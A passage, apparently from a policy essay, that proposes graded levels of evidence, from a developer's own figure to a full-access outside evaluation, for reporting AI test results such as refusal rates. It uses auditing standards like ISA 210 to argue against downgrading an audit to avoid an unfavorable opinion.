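*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI companies. Its AI Assurance Levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is simpler and sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

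A comparison could use levels for individual results. For example, a system's refusal rate of 97 percent could have several kinds of evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The developer's own figure, with no outside check | "The developer reports 97 percent" |
| An outsider reviewed the developer's method and data | "A review found no reason to doubt the developer's figure of 97 percent" |
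| An outsider ran the test on the released system | "An outside test found 97 percent" |
| An outsider chose the tests and saw all the developer's internal results | "An evaluator with full access found 97 percent and no conflicting results" |

Only the last level addresses whether the developer ran several tests and published only the best result, but it is the most expensive and requires the developer's cooperation. The levels describe how far readers can rely on a result, not how safe the system is. A well-checked refusal rate of 60 percent is still worse than a less thoroughly checked rate of 97 percent that turns out to be true.

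Levels could also let developers avoid a bad opinion. A developer that refused to provide evidence for a full audit could ask for a limited review instead and publish the more favorable wording. Under a related auditing standard, ISA 210, an auditor who can't get enough evidence should not agree to turn the audit into a review just so the company can avoid a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An evaluator of AI systems could follow the same rule by fixing the level before the work starts and reporting any later change and the reason for it.
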